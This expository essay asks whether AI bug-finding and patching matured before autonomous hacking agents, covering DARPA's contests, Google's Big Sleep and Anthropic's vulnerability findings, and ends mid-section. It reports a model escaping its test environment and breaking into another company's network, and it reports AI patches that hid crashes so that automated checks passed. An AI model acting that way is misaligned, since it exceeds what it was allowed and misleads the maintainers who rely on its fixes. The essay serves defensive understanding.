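# AI bug-finding and patching versus autonomous hacking agents: which matured first

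## What is being compared, and what would it mean for one side to mature first?

Computer programs contain mistakes, and some of those mistakes let a stranger read, change or take over things the program should protect. Two kinds of AI system that work with such mistakes have developed since 2023. One reads a program's code, finds the mistakes and writes repairs. The other breaks into computer networks, carrying out steps that used to need a skilled person. Both use language models, the technology behind chatbots, and often the same ones. The question is which kind became dependable first, and whether the gap gave the people who defend software any usable time. The answer also bears on a wider claim about AI, that services limited to a narrow job would arrive well before agents that pursue goals on their own.

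A single date for each side can't show which matured first. A system can succeed once in a laboratory years before anyone relies on it, and finding a flaw does not by itself protect the people who run the flawed program. The dates are also unreliable, and following a single flaw from beginning to end is the easiest way to see why.

### The life of one flaw

Hospitals, phone makers and photo sites might all build the same free software library for opening image files into their products. If a programmer adds a feature to the library and forgets to check a file's stated size against its real size, a malformed image could make the library run an attacker's instructions. A flaw like this, which lets someone do what the software should forbid, is called a *vulnerability*. The danger starts when the maintainers release the flawed version and ends for each user when they install a repaired one.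 *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in encryption software, defines a vulnerability's lifetime the same way.

Nobody notices the flaw for three years. During that time it is a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about or for which no patch exists yet. On day 0, a researcher tries *fuzzing*, feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail, and one of them crashes the library. A finder can disclose a flaw or keep it secret, and RAND, the American research institute, has described a long policy debate over whether governments should disclose such discoveries or keep them secret for their own use. This researcher writes privately to the maintainers on day 2 and gives them time to fix the flaw before publication, a practice called *coordinated disclosure*. The *CERT Guide to CVD* is a handbook for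 this practice from the CERT Coordination Center, which has acted as go-between for finders and software makers since 1988.

The maintainers now need a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, divides the work into locating the flaw, writing the change and validating it. The maintainers release the patch on day 30, and the flaw becomes an *n-day*, a vulnerability that is already public and usually has a patch that many users have not installed. The release also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. By day 41 a criminal has a working *exploit*, a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause harm. One hospital installs the patch on day 80. Its *patch gap*, the time between a fix becoming available and its installation on a given machine, is 50 days,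 and the criminal could have used the exploit to break in during the last 39 of them.

The events could have happened in many other orders. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* lists six key events: the software's maker learns of the flaw, the public learns of it, a fix is ready, the fix is installed on users' machines, an exploit becomes public, and somebody observes attacks. Six events can be ordered in 720 ways, but a fix needs a maker who knows about the flaw, and installation needs a fix. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* also assumes that makers immediately learn whatever the public learns and that a published exploit alerts the public, which leaves 70 possible histories. The maker knows of the flaw before anyone observes an attack in 57 of them, a fix is ready by then in 38, and the fix is already installed in only 19. These counts don't measure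 how often each history happens, but they give a rough sense of how much more has to go right at each step.

Real flaws rarely have such complete timelines. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected machine-readable records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They could date public disclosure for 98% of the flaws, a patch for 15.7%, and the report to the maker for none. Of their 3,756 exploitation dates, 2,401 were the day a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited, which may be long after the attacks began. In their first attempt, 40% of the exploitation dates came from one misclassified source that recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. Among flaws patched after exploitation, correcting this error cut the median delay from 39.5 days to 10.6. Disputes over whether defenders are a few weeks ahead or behind have to rely on data of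 this quality.

### Code on a desk, and a network that fights back

The two kinds of AI system enter this story at different places and do different work.

A bug-finding system takes in code and gives out a report, ideally with a patch. In its most complete form it is a *cyber reasoning system*, an automated system that finds vulnerabilities, proves them and writes patches without human help; DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run two contests for such systems. The job has some features that suit a machine very well. The code sits still. The system can run a thousand copies of the program, crash all of them and start again, and no one is the worse for it. Much of the result is also checkable: an input either crashes the program or it doesn't, and after a good patch the same input does no harm and the program still passes its other tests. (A patch can pass the tests and still be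 wrong, so this is a partial check.)

An *intrusion* is a multi-step break-in: scouting, first access, stealing credentials, spreading through the network, taking data. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from the American consultancy Booz Allen, counts seven stages from first scan to final objective. A language model cannot do this by itself, because it only produces text. The surrounding software, or harness, turns it into an agent by giving it a goal, then repeatedly running the commands it writes and returning the results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a general-purpose AI that acts to achieve goals, perhaps over many steps with uncertain outcomes, with little or no human oversight. An *offensive agent* is a language model with tools that plans and carries out the steps of an intrusion.

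One difficulty for such an agent is the length of the attack. If it gets through each of seven stages nine times in ten, it completes the whole chain a little under half the time (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). It can retry a failed stage, but Bengio and colleagues point out that every action an attacker takes on a live network is another opportunity for detection. But they also note the attacker's long-standing advantage, which is that one critical flaw may be enough, while the defender has to find and patch them all. The other difficulty is that the agent usually works without the victim's source code. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the following year's edition of the same report, warn that test results from reading source code do not reliably carry over to settings where the attacker can't see it. They also found that in long attacks, agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they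 had already done, and failed to recover from simple errors.

So far this suggests that bug-finding is the easier job and ought to mature first, but the two jobs overlap less than expected. An intruder doesn't need a new flaw if an old one is still unpatched, or if somebody's password is for sale. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a wave of agent-driven attacks in November 2026, it said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An offensive agent can therefore be dangerous even if it is mediocre at finding zero-days. A bug-finder may also be built as an agent, with a harness and tools, so the two sides differ more in task and setting than in machinery.

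### Four levels of maturity

To compare such different jobs one needs a scale that fits both. Four levels seem enough, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Level | AI that finds and repairs flaws | Offensive agents |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | A system finds a flaw and writes a working patch, at least once | An agent completes an intrusion on a test network, at least once |
| Reliable test performance | It does so across many unfamiliar programs, with known rates of success and false alarm | It completes whole intrusions on several unfamiliar networks in most attempts |
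| Real-world use | Maintainers accept its reports and patches for software that people run | Investigators tie an agent to a break-in at a real, unwilling victim |
| Measurable effect at scale | Across many organisations, fewer machines carry exploitable flaws than before | Across many organisations, break-ins become more frequent, faster or cheaper than before |

Whether performance counts as reliable depends heavily on the test. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students, then solved nothing in a professional one. Whether an attack counts as real-world use depends on how much human help one allows. In November 2025 an AI developer reported an intrusion in which its model had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at critical decisions. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that no one had reported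 a fully autonomous attack from end to end. Booz Allen dates the first to July 2026, when a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's network. Counting partial automation therefore makes the attackers' date about eight months earlier. It seems more sensible to count it, because a victim loses the same data either way, and to state the share of human work each time. The same should apply to bug-finding, since people often check the AI's reports before sending them on.

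Measurable effect at scale is the hardest level to establish. The NCSC's "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which Martin reported, is good evidence of real-world use. To show an effect at scale, one would also want counts from before and after and a way to exclude other causes, since recorded attacks can rise simply because detection improves. The effect of defense is even harder to measure, because its successes are break-ins that never happen.

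The side that reaches one level first may not reach the others first. Suppose a bug-finding system patches its first flaw in January of year one, and an agent completes its first test intrusion that June. The bug-finder also becomes reliable in tests a year before the agent does. Criminals, who need no one's approval, start using agents in the spring of year three. Maintainers are wary of machine-written patches and begin to accept them only that autumn. A rise in break-ins is clear in the statistics by year four, but a fall in exploitable flaws appears only in year six, once enough people have installed the patches. In this case defenders led in tests but attackers led in real use and measured effects, so a writer who used only one of the four levels could honestly report that either side matured first.

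### Ahead in finding, in fixing, or in being protected

A lead can also mean different things at the same level of maturity. In the image library example, the defenders were ahead in finding the flaw, which a friendly researcher discovered on day 0, well before the criminal did. They were also ahead in fixing it, with a patch on day 30 against an exploit on day 41. But the hospital remained exposed until day 80, so it was behind in actual protection, which is what its patients would care about.

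*Cyber Autonomy* (2020) divides the defender's work in nearly the same way, into the time from discovery to announcement, the time to develop a patch, and the time to patch the systems in use. More computing power may shorten the search for flaws, but writing and checking patches is limited by the attention of maintainers, who are often few. Installation depends on thousands of separate owners, some of whom can't switch a machine off on a weekday. It was already slow before any of the present tools existed. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) cites figures from 2015 showing that when an exploit appeared, the median share of computers with the patch was at most 14%, and that it took 45 days from disclosure for half of the vulnerable machines to get it.

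An important exception is software that a company runs on its own servers. The company can install a fix everywhere as soon as it is ready, so a lead in fixing becomes a lead in protection almost at once. With other software, users have to install the fix themselves, and usually someone must tell them why, which also alerts attackers. For this reason, CERT/CC's *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* treats having a fix ready before attacks and having it installed before attacks as separate goals. Announcements about AI bug-finding mostly count flaws found, which is direct evidence of a lead in finding but only indirect evidence of a lead in fixing or protection.

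### Who writes the record

Defenders usually announce their successes, such as finding an old flaw in famous software, and give a date, while attackers have every reason to hide theirs. Attackers can also run an openly downloadable model on private machines, where no AI company sees the traffic. Even a careful investigation may miss the use of AI. Sophos (2026), a security company, could study one group's tools only because the group's development framework was left on a device the company could examine. Sophos says that AI assistance leaves no visible trace in the data from many incidents, so true use is probably higher than any vendor can show. This bias makes attackers' progress look later than it was, so the date of the first known attack is best read as the latest possible date for the first actual one.

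The other bias is commercial, since much of the reporting on both sides comes from companies that sell models or security products. *A tale of two cybers*, a study of threat reports by security firms, found that the firms cover only some threats and publish only part of what they cover, favouring sophisticated attacks on prominent victims. Its sample shows how much research depends on such firms. Of the 700 reports, 629 came from commercial vendors and 71 from independent research centres, according to the technology news site iGuRu (2020). The direction of this bias is less clear. A model developer gains from stories of flaws found and, to some extent, from stories of misuse, since both advertise a powerful product. A firm that sells protection gains from alarm. Booz Allen, which sells cyber services, announces that "autonomous offensive cyber has arrived" and urges the United States to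 speed up its work on AI for both attack and defence. That may well be right, but such claims make autonomous hacking seem to have matured earlier, while secrecy makes it seem to have matured later, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. Accounts from people with nothing to sell, such as volunteer maintainers, victims and public agencies, deserve more weight where they exist.

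## What did DARPA's two automated hacking contests show?

A contest avoids some of these biases. The organiser plants the flaws and knows how many there are, every team works under the same limits, and the losers' results are published alongside the winner's. DARPA held the finals of its two contests in 2016 and 2025, and they give the best early record of what automated defence could do. But DARPA was also promoting its own programme, and some of its headline numbers make the results look better than they were.

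### Machines that attacked and defended

Seven machines competed without human help in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Each received the same small programs, which DARPA had commissioned for the contest, in compiled form without source code. The programs ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system built only for the contest. A machine earned points for keeping its own copies of the programs working, withstanding its rivals' attacks, and proving flaws in the rivals' copies. It could replace a flawed copy with a patched one, but the program then went offline for a round, so a hasty patch could lose more points than the attack it prevented.

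The finalists combined fuzzing with *symbolic execution*. Fuzzing tries random inputs quickly, but if a program misbehaves only when four bytes of its input have exact values, a random guess is right about once in 4.3 billion tries (2^32). Symbolic execution treats those bytes as unknowns. It collects the conditions along one path through the program and passes them to a solver, which returns an input that satisfies them all. Its weakness is the number of paths, since thirty yes-or-no branches in a row can create about a billion (2^30). Finalists commonly ran the fuzzer until it stopped reaching new code, then used the solver to find an input that met the condition blocking it.

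Mayhem, a machine from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million. It then entered the contest for human teams at DEF CON, the annual hacker conference, and finished last.

In the 2016 contest, the same machines handled both attack and defence. To prove a flaw, a machine had to seize control of a rival's program or read secret data from it, so Mayhem could use the same analysis to decide what to patch and what to attack. The contest did not resemble a full intrusion, because the programs were tiny and there were no passwords to steal or network to spread through. It demonstrated automated finding, exploiting and patching of flaws in an artificial environment, without language models, and neither attack nor defence was ahead.

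### A second contest, for defence only

DARPA announced its second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2023. This time, the competing systems would work on real open-source projects written in C and Java, with access to the source code, and would no longer attack each other. To prove they had found a bug, they only needed an input that crashed the program, not a working break-in. The contest could therefore show how good automated defence had become, but it couldn't compare defence with attack.

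The fullest account is *SoK*, a February 2026 analysis of the contest that has the same short title as the survey of automated repair mentioned earlier. Members of Team Atlanta, which won the contest, wrote much of it, along with people from two other finalist teams and Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the event. They had access to the contest's database and all seven finalists' code.

Forty-two teams entered, and seven got through the semifinal in August 2024. Each received $2 million to improve its system before the final in August 2025. The final had 48 scored challenges from 24 projects, which ranged from a 16,000-line library for photo data to Wireshark, a network analysis program of 4.9 million lines. In 16 challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the code. In the other 32, teams had to determine whether a recent change to the code had introduced a flaw. The organisers modelled most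 of the flaws on old published ones but wrote them by hand so that no language model could have seen them in training.

The organizers designed the scoring to reflect how much of a maintainer's time each result would save. A proof earned up to 2 points, a working patch up to 6, and a correct verdict on a warning from an ordinary code scanner up to 1. A system could also bundle its findings about one flaw into a single report, which earned up to 7 points, or lost up to 7 if the findings didn't belong together. Proofs, patches and verdicts lost up to half their value as the deadline approached.

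To discourage guessing, the organisers also reduced each challenge's total according to the share *r* of a team's submissions that were correct. The published penalties fit the formula (1 − *r*)^4, which gives about 6% at *r* = 0.5, 13% at 0.4, and almost nothing at 0.9. This is lenient, because a team could be wrong half the time and keep about 94% of its points. A volunteer maintainer would probably stop reading reports that were wrong that often.

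Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing, $50,000 of credit for language models and about 143 hours. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says the rules prohibited human interaction. Builders therefore could not repair a system that broke down during the round.

### From source code to tested patch

To find the forgotten size check in the previous section's image library, a finalist system would start with the library's source code and a *driver*, a small program that calls the library to open a file. It would compile both with *sanitizers*, extra checks that halt the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. Without sanitizers, many illegal reads would go unnoticed because they do no visible damage.

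Next the fuzzer starts, usually in many copies at once. It changes bytes in sample images and keeps any file that reaches code no earlier file had reached. Most random changes break the file format, so the library rejects the image. Six of the seven systems had a language model read the driver and the surrounding code, work out what a valid file looks like, and write a short Python script that produces such files. The fuzzer then starts from images that the library accepts.

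Five systems also used models to look for flaws directly. In a typical design, a model and conventional code scanners list suspicious places in the code and discard the unlikely ones. An agent with access to a debugger then tries to build a file that triggers a given flaw. Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish split this into two steps, first steering the program to the suspicious line and then making it fail there. Failed attempts were also useful, because a file that almost triggers the flaw is a good starting point for the fuzzer.

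When a file crashes the library, the system runs it again to confirm the crash and compares the crash report with earlier ones, since a fuzzer can hit the same flaw many times. It then submits the file as proof of the flaw and begins the repair. The crash report shows where the program failed, which may be far from the programmer's mistake, so four of the seven systems have a separate step for finding the root cause. An agent searches the code and writes a change. The system then rebuilds the library, replays the crashing file and, in six of the seven designs, runs the project's own tests. If something fails, the system sends the error back to the model for another attempt.

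If a patch passed this loop, teams usually tested it against more crash-causing files before submitting it, to catch patches that stopped only one of them. Shellphish also fuzzed the patched program for five minutes. Theori and two other teams sometimes submitted patches for flaws they hadn't managed to prove, but they limited the number and waited until later in the round.

### How far to trust the language model

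Trail of Bits noted in its preview of the results, *AIxCC finals* (2025), that the finalists disagreed about whether AI should replace traditional tools or supplement them. Many had begun as sceptics of AI. Kathleen Fisher, who headed the DARPA office behind the contest, recalled in the agency's podcast *AIxCC* (2025) that competitors had expected traditional program analysis to win. The three prize-winners ended up giving AI quite different roles.

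Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, ran several kinds of fuzzer, symbolic execution and language models side by side, along with eight different patching agents. The team reasoned that any method was worth including if it found something the others missed. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the team's technical report, has a chapter on custom language models for patching.

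Trail of Bits was more cautious about using models in its system, Buttercup. Its engineers broke the work into fixed steps and used models only where older tools fell short. They avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they believed a mid-range model was good enough for a well-defined task. Theori went furthest in the other direction, letting agents run most of the process.

| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
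|---|---|---|---|
| Role of language models | One of many methods in parallel | Fills gaps in fixed procedures | Agents run most of the process |
| Spending on models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |
| Spending on computing | $73,900 | $18,500 | $20,300 |
| Valid proofs, out of those submitted | 43 of 43 | 28 of 31 | 34 of 55 |
| Correct patches, out of those submitted | 31 of 37 | 19 of 24 | 20 of 63 |
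| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |

(The submission counts leave out duplicates.)

Trail of Bits was the most cautious of the three teams about models, yet it was the only finalist to spend more on them than on computing. Across all seven teams, those that spent more on models generally scored higher. This doesn't show that using models more led to higher scores, because a system that crashed stopped calling models, so low spending partly resulted from failure.

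Theori's result better illustrates the downside of autonomy. Two thirds of its patches were wrong, most of them submitted in bursts on a few challenges, and the accuracy penalty took 16.3 points off its score. Without penalties, it would have come second.

### The numbers, and why they differ

DARPA (2024) reported that the teams' systems together found 22 of 59 planted flaws in the semifinal and patched 15. In the final they found 54 and patched 43, and the average time to produce a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes.

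Published sources still give two sets of percentages for the final. At the award ceremony, the contest's manager said that 77% of the planted flaws had been found and 61% patched, or 54 and 43 out of 70 (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). News reports such as CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* gave the same figures. The contest's administrator later determined that there had been only 63 planted flaws, which raises the percentages to 86% and 68%. The corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these newer figures. *AI Cyber Challenge showcases AI's Power to secure America's hospitals*, from ARPA-H, the health research agency that co-sponsored the contest, includes the same correction.

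The corrected DARPA article contains another error: it gives the 68% as a share of the flaws *identified*. In the final, the systems patched 43 of the 54 flaws they identified, or 80%, compared with 15 of 22, or 68%, in the semifinal. They therefore got somewhat better at patching what they found and much better at finding flaws, with the share found rising from 37% to 86%. Rule changes may explain some of the gain. In the final, teams had more freedom and their own cloud systems, and they no longer had to prove a flaw themselves before their patch could count.

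These figures combine the results of seven systems, and a maintainer would more likely run one. Team Atlanta's system, the best of them, produced 43 valid proofs and 31 correct patches, a few of which may concern flaws that nobody had planted. It patched about half of the flaws in the contest.

Carney defined DARPA's figure of about $152 as the cost of one success, counting a proof, a patch, a verdict and a bundle separately. At that rate, the teams' total spending of $359,000 would have bought some 2,360 successes. Yet the tallies in *SoK* come to only about 590 submissions, right and wrong, after removing duplicates. The $152 therefore seems either to include duplicates or to exclude some of the spending. Dividing each team's total spending by its number of correct patches gives about $1,600 for Theori, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. That is still cheap for finding,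 proving and repairing a flaw, although it excludes the cost of building the systems.

### Flaws that nobody had planted

Because the projects were real, the systems also found real flaws. Team Atlanta's system found one in the database engine SQLite during the semifinal, a few months before Google's Big Sleep found a different one. Openwall (2024), a security project that hosts mailing lists, noted that SQLite's developers had fixed it.

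In the final, DARPA counted 18 real flaws, 12 in Java projects and six in C. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. It is unclear why they patched no real C flaws. The same systems patched many planted flaws in C, so they were able to repair code in that language, and six is a small sample. The maintainers of systemd, a core component of Linux, had independently found and fixed one of the six.

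Later counts are higher. *SoK* lists 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a charity, was responsible for checking the findings and passing them on to maintainers. Writing for the fund in *Hack to the Future*, Woeste reports that its contractor reproduced 27 candidates, some of which turned out not to be security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for office documents, tell users to expect errors of any type when it processes a file, so they don't consider an input that merely causes an error a vulnerability. Google's fuzzing service had already found another candidate, which the project hadn't yet fixed. The number of real flaws therefore depends partly on who decides what counts as one, because a crashing input that was enough proof in the contest didn't always convince maintainers.

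### What decided the ranking

Skill at finding flaws affected the ranking less than one might expect, because several systems broke down during the contest. Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits, mostly because its system kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then almost stopped scoring, probably because of a Wireshark challenge that needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Lacrosse, which came last, produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw before its central scheduling machine ran out of memory and failed. The team 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for patches because of a submission bug. Even Team Atlanta, which won, silently failed on every Apache POI challenge. Its leader, Taesoo Kim, said on DARPA's podcast that the team had found a serious bug in its own system six hours before the deadline and fixed it at five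 in the morning.

*SoK* tested how hard the flaws themselves were by trying much simpler methods on them in the laboratory. Ordinary fuzzing, without any language model, triggered 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs have stricter formats. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, correctly patched 33 flaws when given the crashing inputs. *SoK* estimates that a system that did no more than apply such basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

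Language models helped find some flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed. The finalists found 22 such flaws, 15 of them in challenges that pointed to a recent change in the code. A model can read the change, identify the mistake and write an input that triggers it, even when the input has to satisfy a complicated format or a mathematical condition. Older methods of steering a fuzzer towards changed code found no such flaw that the other systems missed. The systems still struggled with long calculations. None solved either of two planted flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, that required several encryption or encoding steps without a mistake.

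More worryingly, of 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers judged 20 to be wrong. Some hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours along edges. The more accurate contest systems, from Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, did better, but 16–21% of their patches were still incorrect. The automatic checks that make patching seem so suitable for machines therefore miss many errors, so someone who knows the software has to review the patches.

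### Outside the contest

The organisers had already done much of the setup that real software requires. Every scored project came with a driver and build instructions in the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. The organisers excluded five other challenges from the scoring because they had no drivers. Planted flaws may also differ from those that survive years of review in real projects. Timing ended when a system submitted its patch, but hospitals and other users still have to install patches. At the award ceremony, the deputy US health secretary, Jim O'Neill, said that patching a vulnerability in health care can take 491 days on average, as CyberScoop reported. A hospital that takes that long would gain little from receiving a patch a few hours sooner.

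With those limits, August 2025 is a reasonable date for the second level of maturity, reliable test performance, at least on prepared software. The systems had worked on many unfamiliar programs, with known rates of success and error. Real-world use took longer. All seven teams published their code, as the rules required, but more than half a year later Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". Most depended on cloud services that had shut down when the contest ended, and Team Atlanta's needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Trail of Bits had released a laptop version of Buttercup, though, and a few other teams offered ways to run theirs locally. Chin and colleagues built a common framework, moved Team Atlanta's system into it, and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity,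 in eight projects.

DARPA had set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software, with up to $10,000 per project. By the time this effort ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Woeste gives counts for two teams, which may overlap with the 83. FuzzingBrain had reported 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta had reported 25 in 16 projects, of which maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed another eight.

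These fixes are good evidence that maintainers accepted the reports, but weaker evidence about machine-written patches, because a maintainer may confirm a flaw and then write the repair by hand. The people running the systems were also still mostly the people who had built them. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, now hosts Chin and colleagues' framework and FuzzingBrain to encourage wider use. It also wants people to check reports and patches before they reach maintainers. Jeff Diecks of the Linux Foundation explained that when the framework's team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand, between 20% and 40% were wrong, even though they had passed all the automatic tests.

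## When did AI begin finding unknown flaws in real software?

The finalists in DARPA's contest searched software prepared by the organisers, mostly for flaws the organisers had planted. Google was meanwhile trying language models on ordinary software, and it reported its first real discoveries in autumn 2024, almost a year before the contest's final. The dates from then on are fairly easy to establish, but it is harder to tell how much of each discovery was the AI's work. Someone has to choose the program, check the result and write to the maintainers, and announcements often cover these steps only briefly.

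### Giving the model a debugger

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software. In mid-2023 it began building Naptime, a set of tools that lets a language model work roughly as a human researcher does. Glazunov and Brand (2024) described Naptime in June of that year, partly in response to Meta's finding that models did badly when tested on small flawed programs. Meta had given the model a whole file of code and asked for an input that would crash the program, with no room to reason and no way to test its answer.

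In Naptime, the model can look up any part of the code and see where the rest of the program uses it. It guesses what might go wrong, writes a short Python script to produce a suitable input, and runs the program in a debugger, which can pause at a chosen line and show the values there. If nothing breaks, the model revises its guess and tries again, for up to 16 steps in the main tests. When it reports success, separate software checks whether the program crashed. Models were bad at pursuing several ideas in one session, so Glazunov and Brand ran many independent sessions and let each follow its own idea.

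The Naptime researchers reported scores up to 20 times higher than Meta's, but that figure compares many attempts with one. On the easier tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's paper and 1.00 in Naptime with ten or more attempts. With a single attempt it scored 0.71, still a large gain. The single-attempt gain was smaller on the harder tests, where Naptime raised the model's score only from 0.26 to 0.32 after the researchers removed an accidental easy solution. The tools helped more over 20 attempts, raising the score from 0.32 to 0.55.

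Glazunov and Brand didn't think such tools would affect researchers' daily work without substantial further progress. A test always contains a flaw to find, whereas much of a researcher's actual job is working out where to look.

### The first finds, in autumn 2024

By then Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. Its researchers chose where the agent would look. According to Google Project Zero (2024), they picked the database engine SQLite because Team Atlanta's system had found a flaw there during DARPA's contest. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code, threw out the trivial ones, and asked the agent to look for related mistakes that the programmers might have missed. Attackers had been succeeding with the same method, looking for variants of previously patched flaws.

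One run found a flaw in SQLite, which numbers the columns of a table from zero and uses −1 to mean the row's own identifier. One function didn't handle this exception, so it treated −1 as a position in a list and overwrote the memory just before the list. The agent first suspected a different function. Its first test failed because it needed a component missing from that copy of SQLite, so the agent searched the code for a substitute and eventually caused a crash in code it hadn't been targeting. It explained the flaw properly only after it had the crash report. The researchers told SQLite's developers in early October, who fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

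The researchers then ran an ordinary fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time, and it didn't find the flaw. This is weaker evidence for the agent than it sounds, because the fuzzer was poorly suited to database queries. OSS-Fuzz had also missed the flaw, partly because its setup left out the component that contained it. The team thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably find at least as much as Big Sleep could.

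Google's other approach kept the fuzzer and used language models for the tedious preparation. A fuzzer needs a driver to call the code under test, and good drivers take people a long time to write. In August 2023 the OSS-Fuzz team announced that it was using language models to write drivers and repair the ones that wouldn't compile. By November 2024, according to Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), the models could also run the drivers, fix mistakes in them and sort the resulting crashes. The new drivers reached 370,000 more lines of code in 272 projects and led to the discovery of 26 new vulnerabilities.

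OSS-Fuzz had helped fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years, so 26 was about a normal week's total. But these 26 came from projects that fuzzers had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the internet, and had probably been there for two decades. Google reported it on September 16, 2024, a few weeks before the SQLite flaw. It was the earlier AI discovery only if writing the driver counts as finding the flaw. The fuzzer found it, but Google believed that no existing human-written driver could have led the fuzzer to it.

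### A flaw that attackers already had

In July 2025, Google announced in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that Big Sleep had discovered a critical SQLite flaw known only to attackers, and that the company had stopped them from using it. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a software flaw.

People did more of this work than the announcement suggests. A Google spokesperson said in The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* that the company's analysts had seen traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but couldn't tell which flaw it used. They passed these clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, added that a person would otherwise have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. Big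 Sleep therefore had a small area to search, and its users already knew there was a flaw to find. This is still valuable, perhaps more so than finding flaws that nobody is about to use. But Google declined to describe the attackers or the clues, so outsiders can't judge how close the attack was.

It is also unclear whether Google stopped it completely. In June 2026, Android's security bulletin listed a vulnerability that OSV's public database entry, *ASB-A-430889718* (2026), places in Android's copy of SQLite. In a post collected by CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, a user notes that the bulletin marked the flaw as exploited and traces its patch to the one for Big Sleep's discovery. This link is one person's inference, and the post gives a slightly different number for the Android flaw. If the link is right, somebody used the flaw against Android users, before or after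 SQLite's developers fixed it.

That July, Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence, also wrote that her group hadn't yet seen "an agentic attacker or an agentic attack". By Google's account, then, defenders had an agent finding flaws in real software while no one had noticed attackers with anything comparable.

### From single flaws to thousands

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan described a new flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code, found with OpenAI's o3 model. He had been testing whether o3 could find a flaw he already knew about, and noticed the new one while reading its answers. He chose the code and checked the result himself. The start-up XBOW built a more automated system for testing websites. In June 2025 it topped the American ranking on HackerOne, a marketplace where companies pay for reports of flaws. Companies choose what can be tested there, and XBOW's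 staff reviewed the system's reports before sending them. AISLE, another start-up, found all 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL's maintainers announced in January 2026.

The number of reported flaws grew much larger that year. In February Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software found with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic staff or outside researchers had checked them. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it at first gave only to selected organisations. Anthropic said that in a few weeks the model had identified thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. People still chose the targets, since the model looked for flaws "when directed by a user to do so".

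According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, Mythos Preview reads source code, forms hypotheses, runs the software, uses a debugger where needed and writes up what it finds. This is nearly the same loop as Naptime's, so most of the progress since 2024 probably came from better models rather than from the tools around them.

The oldest flaw Anthropic reported had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Computers that exchange data over the internet number what they send. A receiver that has most of a message can reply with the ranges it already has, so that the sender repeats only the missing part. These numbers have a maximum, after which they start again from zero. OpenBSD's code for such replies could go wrong when a number overflowed, and an attacker could use the mistake to crash the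 machine from anywhere on the internet. A crash doesn't give the attacker access, but it can take a company's firewall offline. According to Help Net Security, the search took roughly 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000. That total is a fairer price for the flaw than the cost of one run, about $20, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Anthropic also hired security contractors to review 198 of the findings. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. However, the contractors reviewed only a small share of the thousands of findings, and they may not have known each program as well as its maintainers do. Maintainers' verdicts are harder to collect because there are so many projects. The fullest public account of them comes from curl, the data-transfer tool that DARPA also used in its final.

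### What curl's maintainers received

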